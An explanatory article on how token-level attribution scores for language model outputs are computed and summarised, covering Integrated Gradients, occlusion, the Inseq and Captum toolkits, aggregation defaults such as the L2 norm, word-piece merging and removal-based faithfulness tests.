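# How Token-Level Attribution Scores Are Summarised to Explain Language Model Outputs

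## Attribution scores and the ways of summarising them

Token-level attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a language model's output. A token is a unit of text that the model reads or writes, often a word or part of a word. An attribution method gives each input token an attribution score for how much it contributed to something the model computed, such as the probability of one word in its answer. An answer usually has many tokens, and the method produces a list of scores for each of them, so the lists together form a table of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Few people read such a table cell by cell. Most average the scores or keep only the largest, then report the tokens that rank highest. Which tokens rank highest depends on the method of summarising as well as on the scores.

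### How a language model writes

A language model generates text one token at a time. At every step, it uses the prompt and the tokens generated so far (the generated prefix) to compute a number, the logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The software picks one token according to those probabilities and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. The model never outputs the probability of a whole sentence, which has to be calculated from next-token probabilities. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) derives its own scoring method from this constraint.

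Building it is easy, because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply and their logarithms therefore add:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*ₜ is the output token at position *t*, and *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the generated prefix before it. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, and a rise of 0.69 nats doubles a probability. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) explains this sum by giving each prompt token a single score for the entire output. Other methods explain each output token separately.

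An explanation normally concerns an existing answer. The explainer keeps the answer's wording fixed, runs the model over it again, and looks up the probability the model assigns to each token given all the tokens before it. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for example, changes the prompt but not the answer, so any change in the answer's probability comes from the prompt.

The choice of which quantity to explain can change how attribution scores rank the prompt tokens, even before the scores are summarised. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) compares the rankings produced by explaining the logit, the log-probability and the probability of the same output token. The rank correlations between them range from 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean an identical order.

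### Gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion

A gradient measures how fast a model's output changes when one of its input numbers changes very slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used gradients to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on an image classifier. In a linear model, the score for a class is a weighted sum of pixel values, and the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. A single backward pass through the network computes all of these weights, which are used to make a saliency map. Because a colour pixel has three channels, and so three gradient values, Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value as the pixel's score. The method therefore summarised several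 scores as one from the start.

A token enters the model as an embedding, which is a vector, so its gradient is also a vector and must be reduced to a single score. *Usable XAI*, a survey by Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), explains that some methods use the gradient's length (its norm) as the score, while others multiply the gradient by the embedding element by element and add up the products. Only the second kind of score can show that a token counted against the output, because a vector's length is never negative.

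A known problem with plain gradients is that they can give a score of zero to an input that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient method gives *x* a score of zero, even though moving *x* from 0 to 2 is what changed the output from 0 to 1. When a language model is nearly certain of its next token, its output is flat in much the same way.

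Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the input with a baseline *x*′ that stands for the absence of information, and collects the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The score of the *i*-th input number is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where *F* is the quantity to explain and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input). In words: take the average slope along the way and multiply it by the distance travelled. In the small example the slope is 1 over the first half of the way and 0 over the second, the average is one half, the distance is 2, and the score comes out at 1, as it should.

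In general, the scores of all input numbers add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), the change from the baseline. This property is called completeness. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". A score of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the total change, and a score of −0.3 subtracts 0.3 from it. Completeness also lets users check the calculation, since software approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the true difference, and they advise developers to compare the two and add steps if they are not close.

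Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. Suppose *F* returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients credits the whole rise to the first number, while the Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, credits half to each. Both sets of scores add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one over the other seems somewhat subjective. They argue for Integrated Gradients using a list of axioms that single it out. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts that several such lists lead to the same method but adds that each fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Integrated Gradients also requires a choice of baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend embeddings filled with zeros,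 which correspond to no text, because training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings.

Occlusion does without slopes. It covers a part of the input and records what happens to the output. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this with portions of images, and Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did it with the words of film reviews. They erased one word at a time and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct sentiment label. Some words got negative scores, meaning that the model did better without them. In a very favourable review that spoke of the summer's "smartest bonehead comedy", the word "bonehead" scored −0.82. It had pulled the model towards the wrong label. In its simplest form the score of input token *n* is

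$$a_n = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid \tilde{x}_n)$$

with the *n*-th token covered in the second term.

One can cover a token by deleting it, replacing it with a mask, or overwriting it with the marker that ends a text, as Liang and colleagues do. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* keeps the position and lets its value range over the whole vocabulary, so the prompt does not get shorter. These methods can give different scores, just as different baselines can. Occlusion also treats words as independent, as Wu and colleagues point out, although words overlap in what they convey. If a prompt names a city twice, covering either mention alone may change nothing. Both mentions then score near zero, although the answer may well depend on at least one being present. Because of this overlap, occlusion scores need not add up to the effect of covering all the tokens at once.

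*DeltaTrace* combines the two ideas. Liang and colleagues run the model twice over the same response, once with the original prompt and once with all the tokens under study overwritten, and measure the difference in the response's log-probability. They then divide that difference among the tokens in one backward pass, using the slope between the two runs at each operation instead of the slope at a single point. Each score's sign shows whether the token supports or opposes the response, and the scores add up to the measured difference.

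People often choose a method by how much computation it needs. By Wu and colleagues' estimates, for a 200-token prompt and a 50-token answer, occlusion takes about 200 forward passes, multiplying gradients by embeddings takes 50 backward passes, and Integrated Gradients with 100 steps takes about 5,000 backward passes.

### The score table

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues produced a table of scores by applying Integrated Gradients to a translation system and attributing the probability of each German output token to the English input tokens. For "good morning ladies and gentlemen", the German "und" was attributed mostly to "and", and "morgen" mostly to "morning". Wu and colleagues show such a table for a chat model that was asked about the president of France in 1250 and replied that there was none. The opening words of the reply were attributed largely to "Who" and "president", and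 the mention of the year at its end was attributed largely to the year in the question.

A score table generally has one row per input token and one column per output token. Each cell corresponds to a token pair and holds the input token's score for the output token. With 200 input tokens and 50 output tokens, the table has 10,000 cells. The rows can also include generated tokens, since the model uses them as input when it generates later ones. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) scores each generated token against all the tokens before it.

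Aggregation replaces several of these scores by one. Four operations cover most of what people do:

- The mean over output tokens averages along a row and leaves one score per input token.
- The mean over input tokens averages down a column and leaves one score per output token.
- The maximum keeps the largest score in a row (or column) and ignores the others.
- Top-k selection sorts all the cells of the table, keeps the k largest token pairs and drops the rest.

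Each of them can work on the signed scores or on their magnitudes, that is, the scores without their signs.

The table below uses invented scores to show how much the results of these operations can differ. It has four input tokens and four output tokens, and the scores can be read as changes in log-probability.

| Invented scores | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Signed mean | Mean magnitude | Maximum |
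|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "." | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | **0.30** | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "France" | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.90** |
| "not" | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 | **0.55** | 0.60 |
| "the" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| *Signed mean of the column* | 0.475 | −0.05 | 0.2375 | −0.0125 | | | |
| *Mean magnitude of the column* | 0.475 | 0.25 | 0.2375 | 0.2375 | | | |

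The three summaries each rank a different token first from the same scores in the table. The signed mean ranks the full stop first, at 0.30, ahead of "France" at 0.25, and ranks "not" last, at exactly zero. The mean magnitude ranks "not" first, at 0.55, and the maximum ranks "France" first, at 0.90.

Now take the five largest token pairs by magnitude. They are "France" with the first output token (0.90) and "not" with all four (0.60, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.50). The full stop, which won by signed mean, does not appear at all, because none of its cells is large. Somebody who published the signed means and somebody who published the top five pairs would tell two stories about one output, and a reader with only one of the stories could not guess the other. The sign matters here as well. Whoever sorts by signed value keeps 0.90, 0.60 and 0.50 and then has to fill two places from the full stop's four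 tied cells, so the full stop comes back in. (A different k would change the list again.)

Each column mean summarises the scores for one output token. By signed mean, the input tokens support the first output token most (0.475) and on balance slightly oppose the second (−0.05) and the fourth (−0.0125). By mean magnitude, the second output token rises from last place to second, with 0.25. Its column contains 0.60 of opposition and 0.40 of support, which mostly cancel in the signed mean, so a reader who sees only −0.05 cannot distinguish it from a column of scores near zero.

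### Why positive and negative scores cancel

The scores for "not" sum to zero because its positive and negative effects cancel. The token raises the first output token by 0.60 and lowers the second by 0.60, then raises the third by 0.50 and lowers the fourth by 0.50. A sum therefore gives the same result for strong effects that balance as for no effect at all. Taking absolute values before adding gives 2.20 for the same row.

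The zero can be a valid score for the whole output. The log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and Integrated Gradients is linear, meaning that the scores for a sum are the sums of the scores. If the table held Integrated Gradients scores for log-probabilities, the row total of "not" would be its score for the whole output, and a total of zero would mean that the token made no net contribution to the difference from the baseline. That total helps explain why the model produced the entire sentence with the probability it did, but it is badly misleading as a measure of whether "not" affected the model at all.

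In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the parameters of a small language model into parts and compute how strongly one part influences another, summed over a dataset. Because signed attributions may cancel across examples, they add an unsigned variant for finding strong interactions. This is similar to averaging the magnitudes of prompt-token scores, but their scores connect parts of the model, and the variant takes the absolute value of the target part's activation rather than of each score. A contribution counts as positive if it pushes that activation further from zero and negative if it pulls it back, so some cancellation can remain, unlike in a mean magnitude.

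Summing magnitudes loses a check that signed scores allow. In the invented table, the signed scores add up to 2.60. With Integrated Gradients, that total would have to equal the measured change from the baseline, and a user could check it. The magnitudes add up to 4.80, which equals no measured quantity. *XU-RS* (2026), a method for explaining a measure of a language model's uncertainty, ranks tokens by a non-negative magnitude and checks the arithmetic with the signed sum. Positive and negative contributions can still cancel within a token's score, because the method adds them up before it takes the magnitude.

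The right summary depends on what someone wants to find out. The signed mean identifies tokens that push in the same direction for most of the output, so it suits questions about the output as a whole. The mean magnitude is better for measuring how much a token moved the output in any direction, but a high value doesn't show whether the token helped or hindered. The maximum finds one strong link. For example, "France" may have determined a single output token and had no effect on the rest. If that one token is the answer and the others are grammar, the maximum is the only one of the three that shows the importance of "France". It is also the most fragile, since a single faulty score can rank a token first. Top-k selection also favours strong links and preserves which output token each link leads to, but it discards influence that is weak but persistent.

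*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* leaves punctuation and formatting markers out of its scores to reduce noise. In the invented table, this rule would remove the full stop, which ranks first under the signed mean, and put "France" first there too. The explanation would look more sensible, but it would be more accurate only if the model did not depend on the full stop, and that cannot be determined from the scores.

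### Faithfulness and removal tests

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model's output depended on. It differs from plausibility, which is how reasonable the explanation seems to a reader. An explanation that names "France" seems more reasonable than one that names a full stop, but this is not evidence that the model relied more on "France".

An explanation is usually checked with a removal test, which deletes or masks the tokens that the explanation names and measures how the model's probability for its original output changes. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's two common forms. Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's answer changes when the most important tokens are removed, and sufficiency measures how much it changes when only those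 tokens are kept. For a faithful explanation, the first change should be large and the second small.

To run the test, Liang and colleagues mask the prompt tokens in 20 steps, from the highest score to the lowest, and compute the log-probability of the same response after each step. They rescale the results so that the full prompt and the fully masked prompt mark the two ends, and take the area under the curve. A good ranking makes the curve fall early, so a smaller area is better. On 100 mathematics problems with the model Qwen3-8B, *DeltaTrace* reached 0.232, against 0.349 for FlashTrace, an earlier method. For this test the authors rank tokens by signed score. Ranking by magnitude would put tokens that oppose the response near the top, and masking those tokens raises the response's probability.

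A removal test depends on its target as much as a summary does. Suppose the invented scores were exact, so that covering an input token lowered the log-probability of each output token by the score in the corresponding cell. Covering the full stop would then lower the log-probability of the whole output by 1.20 nats, dividing its probability by about 3.3. Covering "France" would divide it by about 2.7, and covering "not" would leave it unchanged. A test on the whole output would therefore favour the signed mean and count against the mean magnitude, even though covering "not" would make the first output token 45 per cent less likely and the second 82 per cent more likely. If the test measured only the first output token, covering "France" would have the largest effect. A removal test can show that a summary is faithful with respect to a stated quantity, but the tester has to choose that quantity.

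Sundararajan and colleagues had already objected to the test itself in 2017, because an input with pieces missing may look unlike anything the network met in training, and its score may drop for that reason alone. They could not think of an empirical test that separated the effects of a bad attribution method from those of a misbehaving model or of the removal itself, so they turned to axioms. Sun and colleagues repeat the point about unnatural inputs and add that removal tests have no known correct explanation to compare with.

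They build cases in which the correct explanation is known. They give a model a passage that contradicts what it learned in training, for instance one that places the headquarters of the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara. If the model then answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and a good explanation should attribute the answer to that passage. Integrated Gradients was inaccurate in most settings across five models and four datasets. All four methods tested got worse as the passages grew longer, and all of them favoured certain positions when there were two passages. Integrated Gradients and occlusion favoured the passage nearer the question. These faults are in the scores themselves, so choosing between the mean and the maximum cannot fix them.

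Checks against known evidence and removal tests do not always agree. In one of Liang and colleagues' retrieval tasks, the model had to look up eight keys hidden among distractors. The top tenth of DeltaTrace's ranking contained 13.6 per cent of the annotated evidence, against 7.7 per cent for FlashTrace, yet DeltaTrace did worse on the removal test, scoring 0.429 against 0.352, where lower is better. Part of the disagreement may come from the measures, since one covers only the top of the ranking and the other covers all of it. The model may also have relied on something other than the evidence people annotated. Sundararajan and colleagues saw this with a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, where Integrated Gradients gave credit to the leaf as well as the insect.

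## Merging vector components and word pieces: the Inseq toolkit

A score table from a gradient method is already a summary, because software has reduced a vector of component scores to one number in each cell. Inseq (2023) is a Python toolkit that does this reduction for users. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit*, describe it as a common interface to many attribution methods. Tools built on Inseq, including LLMCheckup and ELIA, can inherit its defaults.

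Most users never see the reduction. The introductory example in *Intepretability for Sequence Generation Models*, Inseq's page on the Python Package Index, applies Integrated Gradients to a French translation with one command and displays the result with another. An accompanying remark reads "token-level aggregation is handled automatically". The smallest GPT-2 model has 768 components per embedding, so a table of 10,000 cells starts out as 7.68 million scores. The display command reduces these to 10,000, and Inseq raises an error if the table still has a third dimension afterwards.

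By default, Inseq first reduces each vector to one number and then normalises the scores for each output token. If the user asks, it then merges word pieces or longer spans.

The defaults described below come from code that predates version 0.7. According to piwheels' *inseq*, a listing of releases, version 0.6.0 came out in April 2024, 0.7.0 on 2 February 2026 and the current 0.7.1 on 6 March 2026. The title of the 0.7.0 release includes "New Aggregators" (Gitpedia's *Inseq*, 2026), so users of the current version should check the defaults before relying on them. Negative scores from Integrated Gradients, for example, would be a sign that the default has changed.

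### Reducing a vector to one number

Inseq offers seven functions for combining scores. The table applies each to 0.3, −0.7 and 0.1, which the toolkit's documentation uses as an example of merging a span of tokens. The arithmetic is the same when the numbers are components of one embedding.

| Function | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Add the scores | −0.30 |
| Mean | Divide the sum by three | −0.10 |
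| Maximum | Take the highest signed score | 0.30 |
| Minimum | Take the lowest signed score | −0.70 |
| Largest magnitude | Take the score furthest from zero and keep its sign | −0.70 |
| Product | Multiply the scores | −0.021 |
| L2 norm | Square the scores, add them and take the square root | 0.77 |

Summing a token's embedding components ranks tokens in the same order as averaging them. The sum and the mean differ by a factor of three in the table, but every token in a model has the same number of components, so the mean divides all the sums by the same number. The choice can affect the ranking only in the later step, when word pieces are merged, because words differ in how many pieces they have.

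The default function depends on the attribution method. For gradient methods, including Integrated Gradients, Inseq takes the L2 norm. For attention weights, the proportions in which a model mixes information from different tokens, it averages over all the model's layers and attention heads. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, so each token pair has 144 weights, and a head that puts 0.9 of its weight on one token adds only about 0.006 to that token's mean. Occlusion already gives one score per token, so Inseq leaves those scores unchanged by default.

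Inseq also leaves occlusion scores unnormalised by default. Running Integrated Gradients and occlusion on the same sentence with default settings therefore produces heatmaps in different units. The Integrated Gradients heatmap shows non-negative shares, while the occlusion heatmap shows signed changes in the model's output. Only the occlusion heatmap can therefore show a negative score for a token that opposes the output.

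Earlier versions of the toolkit kept the sign for gradient methods too. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of inseq*, which reproduces the release notes, the default before version 0.3.3 was to sum the components and divide by the norm of all the scores at that generation step. Version 0.3.3, released five weeks after version 0.3.2 came out in December 2022, instead took the L2 norm of the components and divided the scores so that they add up to one. A researcher who upgraded from 0.3.2 to 0.3.3 and reran Integrated Gradients with the default settings on the same model and sentence would no longer have seen any negative scores.

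Inseq's documentation was not fully updated to match the change in version 0.3.3. The description of the relevant class first gives the mean as the default, then the old sum for gradient methods, while the code selects the norm. The `inseq.explain` command displays these descriptions, so it is not a safe way to look up a default. The project asks researchers to name the release they used when they cite it, and this change is a good reason to do so.

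### What the norm removes

The vectors (0.3, −0.7, 0.1) and (−0.3, 0.7, −0.1) have the same norm, 0.77, but their sums are −0.3 and 0.3. If these are Integrated Gradients scores for two tokens, the first token lowers the explained quantity and the second raises it by the same amount, but taking the norm hides this difference.

It can also change the order of tokens. Suppose a prompt has two tokens and each embedding has three components, with these invented Integrated Gradients scores:

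| Token | Component scores | Sum | L2 norm | Share by sum | Share by norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, −0.5, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 14% | 67% |
| B | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 86% | 33% |

By completeness, the six component scores add up to the change from the baseline, which is 0.70. Token B accounts for 0.60 of it, but the norm ranks token A first, with twice token B's score, because A has large components with opposite signs.

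For the components of an embedding, the sum is a better estimate than the norm of what the whole token contributes relative to the baseline, because the components enter and leave the model together. One argument for the norm is that token A does a great deal inside the model and the sum hides this. That argument is stronger when scores cancel across output tokens, where both effects are real, than when they cancel within an embedding.

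Even when no scores are negative, the norm depends on how a contribution is spread across components. A contribution of 0.6 in a single component has a norm of 0.6, but the same contribution spread evenly over nine components has a norm of 0.2.

For plain gradients, the norm has a clear meaning. Each component of a gradient is a slope, not a contribution. Adding up the slopes gives the effect of increasing every component of the embedding by the same small amount, which is an arbitrary change. The norm gives the steepest slope in any direction, so it measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the token's embedding. Inseq also applies the norm by default to contribution scores, where it doesn't measure anything a user could readily name.

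The release notes in Ecosyste.ms give two reasons for the change. The first is that positive scores with a fixed total make it easier to understand what each input contributes. The notes also cite good results for this kind of aggregation on transformer models in Bastings and colleagues' *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2022). That paper evaluated text classifiers, which make a single decision about a text. Its results support using the norm to find the tokens a classifier relies on, but a generated answer has many output tokens, and a prompt token may help some of them and hinder others.

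The loss of direction matters most in contrastive attribution, which explains why a model chose one token over another. Sarti and colleagues give the example of an English-to-Italian translation in which the model produced the masculine "il" instead of the feminine "la". They take the gradient of a contrast between the two and find that the English word "manager" is important for this choice.

Under the default norm, though, the score for "manager" does not show whether the word favoured "il" or "la". If *g* is the gradient of the probability of "il" minus that of "la", the gradient for the reverse question is −*g*, which has the same norm. A heatmap explaining "why il and not la" would therefore be identical to one explaining "why la and not il", as long as both alternatives follow the same generated prefix. The score still indicates that "manager" mattered to the choice. It is plausible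 that the word pushed the model towards the masculine form, but checking this would take a signed score or a removal test.

### Dividing each column by its total

After the reduction, the toolkit scales the scores for each output token so that they add up to one, which makes each score a share of the credit for that token. If the user has asked for scores for both the prompt and the generated prefix, the two sets together add up to one.

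Shares make columns easy to compare by eye, but they hide how much credit there was to distribute. Suppose two prompt tokens have norms of 8 and 2 for one output token, and 0.08 and 0.02 for the next. Both columns become 0.8 and 0.2. The second output token was a hundred times less sensitive to the prompt, and nothing in the heatmap shows it. Anyone who then averages along the rows gives the two columns equal weight. (Users can switch the normalisation off with a single argument.)

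Shares also tend to shrink as the answer grows, because the total is divided among more tokens. Sarti and colleagues show a model completing "To innovate one should" with "think outside the box". The share of "innovate" falls from 0.70 for "think" to 0.45 for "outside", 0.20 for "the" and 0.15 for "box", and they conclude that importance shifts to the earlier words of the idiom. Part of that fall could be dilution, since the total is divided among four tokens for "think" and seven for "box". An equal share would be 0.25 for "think", and "innovate" has 2.8 times that. For "box", an equal share would be 0.14, and "innovate" has barely more. The shift is therefore real in this example, and dilution explains only some of the fall.

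Inseq can also weight each column by a quantity measured at that step, such as the probability of the output token. In the same example, the model gave "think" a probability of 0.50 and "outside" a probability of 0.82. Multiplying by these probabilities changes the two scores of "innovate" from 0.70 and 0.45 to 0.35 and 0.37. Its strongest link moves from "think" to "outside", so a caption that gives only the strongest link would change too. Both versions are valid. The unweighted score is a share of credit within one step, and the weighted score reduces that share more when the model gave the output token a lower probability.

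Another function subtracts one table from another so users can compare two versions of a sentence. The result can again contain negative numbers, even when both tables contain only shares. If a token's share goes from 0.4 in the first version to 0.3 in the second, the difference is −0.1. The minus sign means that the token's share of the credit fell, but a reader could easily think it means that the token counted against the output.

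### Joining word pieces

Tokenisers often split a word into several tokens, but readers generally want one score per word. Inseq has a function that finds the pieces of each word and merges their scores, and a more general one that merges any contiguous spans the user lists, including whole sentences. By default, both functions take the score with the largest magnitude and keep its sign. Scores computed with the L2 norm are never negative, so for them this is the maximum.

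The choice of rule matters because words have different numbers of pieces. In the invented column below, one word has three pieces and two words have one piece each. The five scores add up to 1.

| Word | Scores of its pieces | Sum | Mean | Largest magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-piece word | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | **0.60** | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One-piece word | 0.30 | 0.30 | **0.30** | **0.30** |
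| Another one-piece word | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| *Column total* | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

By sum, the three-piece word ranks first with twice the score of its nearest rival. By mean or by largest magnitude, it ranks second. The sum favours words with many pieces, so if every token had the same score, the word with the most pieces would rank first. The mean can understate a multi-piece word when one piece carries all the information, since a word with pieces of 0.45, 0 and 0 averages only 0.15. The largest magnitude gives that word 0.45, but it gives the same score to a word with three pieces of 0.45.

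The bottom row shows a second consequence. Inseq normalises before it merges and does not normalise again, so the merged column no longer adds up to one. Merging by maximum keeps only 0.20 of the long word's 0.60. The one-piece word's 0.30 is 30 per cent of the credit in the original column but half of the total in the merged column. A reader who knows that the toolkit produces shares would misread the merged score as 30 per cent.

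Merging the pieces of an output word can instead raise the total. If an output word has two pieces, it has two columns that each add up to one. Adding the columns gives a total of two, averaging them gives one, and taking the larger score in each row gives between one and two. To keep the total at one, a user would have to add the scores for the pieces of input words and average those for the pieces of output words. A single merging call in Inseq applies the same function to both input and output, but the user can export the table at token level and then merge it with two different rules.

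When Inseq merges the pieces of an output word, it correctly multiplies their probabilities, so pieces with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 give a word probability of 0.45. The matching rule for signed Integrated Gradients scores of log-probabilities is to add them, as with the scores for a whole output. Inseq does not do this by default, so it displays the probability of the entire word next to scores that may each come from a different piece of it.

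With signed scores, the default rule of keeping the score with the largest magnitude can also let a small change in the scores flip the sign of the merged score. Suppose a tokeniser splits "unhappy" into "un", with a score of −0.6, and "happy", with a score of 0.5. The merged score is −0.6. If a slightly different prompt changes the two scores to −0.5 and 0.6, the merged score becomes 0.6, while the sum moves only from −0.1 to 0.1. Under the default rule, the word appears to have a strong negative effect in one case and a strong positive effect in the other, whereas the sum shows that the scores of its parts nearly cancel in both.

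The order of the steps can change the result too. For example, suppose a word has two pieces with component scores (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.4). Reducing each vector to its norm first gives 0.3 and 0.4, and the maximum is 0.4. Merging the pieces first, by taking the maximum of each component, gives (0.3, 0.4), which has a norm of 0.5. If both steps used sums, the order would make no difference.

Merging word pieces assumes that Inseq has identified the words correctly. By default, Inseq looks for the ▁ symbol that the SentencePiece tokeniser puts at the start of each word, and joins every token without one to the token before it. GPT-2's tokeniser marks words with a different character. If the user does not specify that character, Inseq logs a warning and leaves the pieces unmerged, so the heatmap remains at token level.

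Punctuation usually has no marker, so it is merged into the preceding word. If "France" scores 0.10 and the question mark after it scores 0.40, the merged unit "France?" scores 0.40 under the default rule. A reader would naturally attribute that score to the country's name, although it comes from the question mark. A comment in the code describes a related case at the boundary between prompt and answer. When the prompt is "Hello world" and the model continues with a comma, the merged output token appears as "world,", but its score as an output comes from the comma alone because the model did not generate "world".

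### When the choice changes the ranking

If scores are non-negative, the sum of a word's pieces is at least its highest piece score and at most that score multiplied by the number of pieces. So when the maximum ranks word B above word A, the sum can reverse the order only if A's highest score multiplied by its number of pieces exceeds B's highest score. In the table above, the three-piece word's limit is 3 × 0.20 = 0.60, which exceeds the one-piece word's 0.30, and the sum does reverse the order. If the one-piece word had scored 0.65, it would have ranked first under every rule.

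The choice of merging rule can therefore make only a limited difference in ordinary English text, because many common words are single tokens and most of the others have few pieces. It can matter more for rare names, long numbers, technical terms and languages that a tokeniser splits more finely. These are often the words a reader cares about. In a question about an obscure person, the name may have five pieces while each surrounding word has one, and the merging rule can then determine whether the name appears in the explanation at all.

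The reduction of embedding components has no comparable safeguard. A vector with 768 components and a norm of 1 can have a sum anywhere between −27.7 and 27.7, so a reader can infer almost nothing about the size of the sum from the norm, and nothing about its sign. The extremes are unlikely in practice, but because the range is so wide, this first and least visible step deserves more attention than the merging of word pieces, which a reader can at least notice in the labels. A user with Integrated Gradients scores can test the effect by running the reduction once with the sum and once with the norm, and checking whether the same tokens rank highest.

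Even if the merging rules agreed on a word's score, the score could still be unfaithful, because every rule starts from scores for separate pieces. According to Ecosyste.ms, Inseq's occlusion method replaces the embedding of one token at a time with that of an "unknown" token. If a word is split into "phen", "omen" and "al", the method measures the effect of replacing each piece while the other two remain. Those two may be enough for the model to produce the same output, in which case all three scores are low and no merging rule can recover the effect of losing the whole word. Replacing all three pieces at once measures that effect directly, and takes one run of the model instead of three.

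## Combining scores across the output: Captum and PromptExp

Merging word pieces makes a score table easier to read, but the table still has a column for every output word. Someone who asks which parts of a prompt produced an answer usually wants one score per prompt token for the whole answer, and most software gets it by adding or averaging the scores in each row. The total is sometimes exactly the token's contribution to the answer, but sometimes it doesn't correspond to anything the model computed.

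### Captum's token scores and sequence scores

Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods for PyTorch, has supported language models since version 0.7 and returns both the score table and the combined scores. Its tutorial gives a Llama 2 chat model the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include" and explains the continuation "playing guitar, hiking, and spending time with his family." The prompt has 18 tokens and the continuation 15, so Captum returns a table of 270 token scores and 18 combined sequence scores, one for each prompt token.

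Captum computes sequence scores in two ways. For gradient methods, it explains the log-probability of each output token in turn. It adds up the attributions of each embedding's components with their signs, whereas Inseq takes their norm by default, and it leaves out any scores for the generated prefix (whether to score the prefix is a separate choice). It then adds up each prompt token's scores across the output. For methods that perturb the prompt, such as occlusion, Captum computes the log-probability of the whole continuation as well as those of its tokens, and explains this total as if it were one more output token. A user of occlusion can therefore check that a prompt token's 15 scores add up to its sequence score.

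Captum's documentation page *LLM Attribution Classes* lists two methods, Lime and KernelShap, that return only sequence scores. Both fit a simple model to the effects of many perturbations. If a sequence score looks odd, users of these methods can't check it against a table of scores for each output token.

When the tutorial runs Integrated Gradients on the prompt about Dave, "lives" gets the highest sequence score, although most readers would probably have guessed "interests" or "lawyer". The score alone cannot show whether "lives" had one strong link or fifteen weak ones. In another run, the tutorial compares "Palm Coast" with "Seattle" and finds that "Palm Coast" favours "playing golf" but counts against "hiking". These effects offset each other in the sequence score.

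### When the scores add up

Log-probabilities add up over the tokens of an answer, so scores that explain them can add up too. Write *F*ₜ(*x*) for the log-probability of the output token at position *t*, given the prompt *x* and the generated prefix, and *F*(*x*) for the sum over all positions. Occlusion compares *x* with the prompt in which token *n* is covered, so the token's score for the whole answer is

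$$F(x) - F(\tilde{x}_n) = \sum_t F_t(x) - \sum_t F_t(\tilde{x}_n) = \sum_t \big(F_t(x) - F_t(\tilde{x}_n)\big)$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the token's scores in the table, so adding along the row gives the same result as explaining the whole answer directly. This holds for any method that is linear in the quantity it explains, including Integrated Gradients.

Adding up scores also works for part of an answer. The scores for output tokens 5 to 8 add up to the score for the log-probability of those four tokens, given the prompt and the output tokens before them. For prompts that contain images, one of Captum's plotting functions accepts a range of output tokens and adds up their scores.

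The derivation requires the answer's wording to stay fixed, because each *F*ₜ must refer to the same output token after the same prefix on both sides of the subtraction. It also requires the same baseline for every output token. If software masks a prompt token when it explains the first output token but deletes it when it explains the second, the sum of the two scores measures neither the effect of masking nor the effect of deletion on the whole answer.

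Averaging over several replacements is safe if the software averages log-probabilities or scores, as Captum does when a user asks for several trials. Averaging probabilities separately for each output token can give the wrong probability for the whole answer. Suppose a covered token has two equally likely replacements, and each of two output tokens has a probability of 0.9 with one replacement and 0.1 with the other. The probability of the two-token answer is (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41, but averaging separately for each output token gives 0.5 and 0.5, and a product of only 0.25. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* avoids this error by averaging the probability of the complete response over the possible replacements before taking the logarithm.

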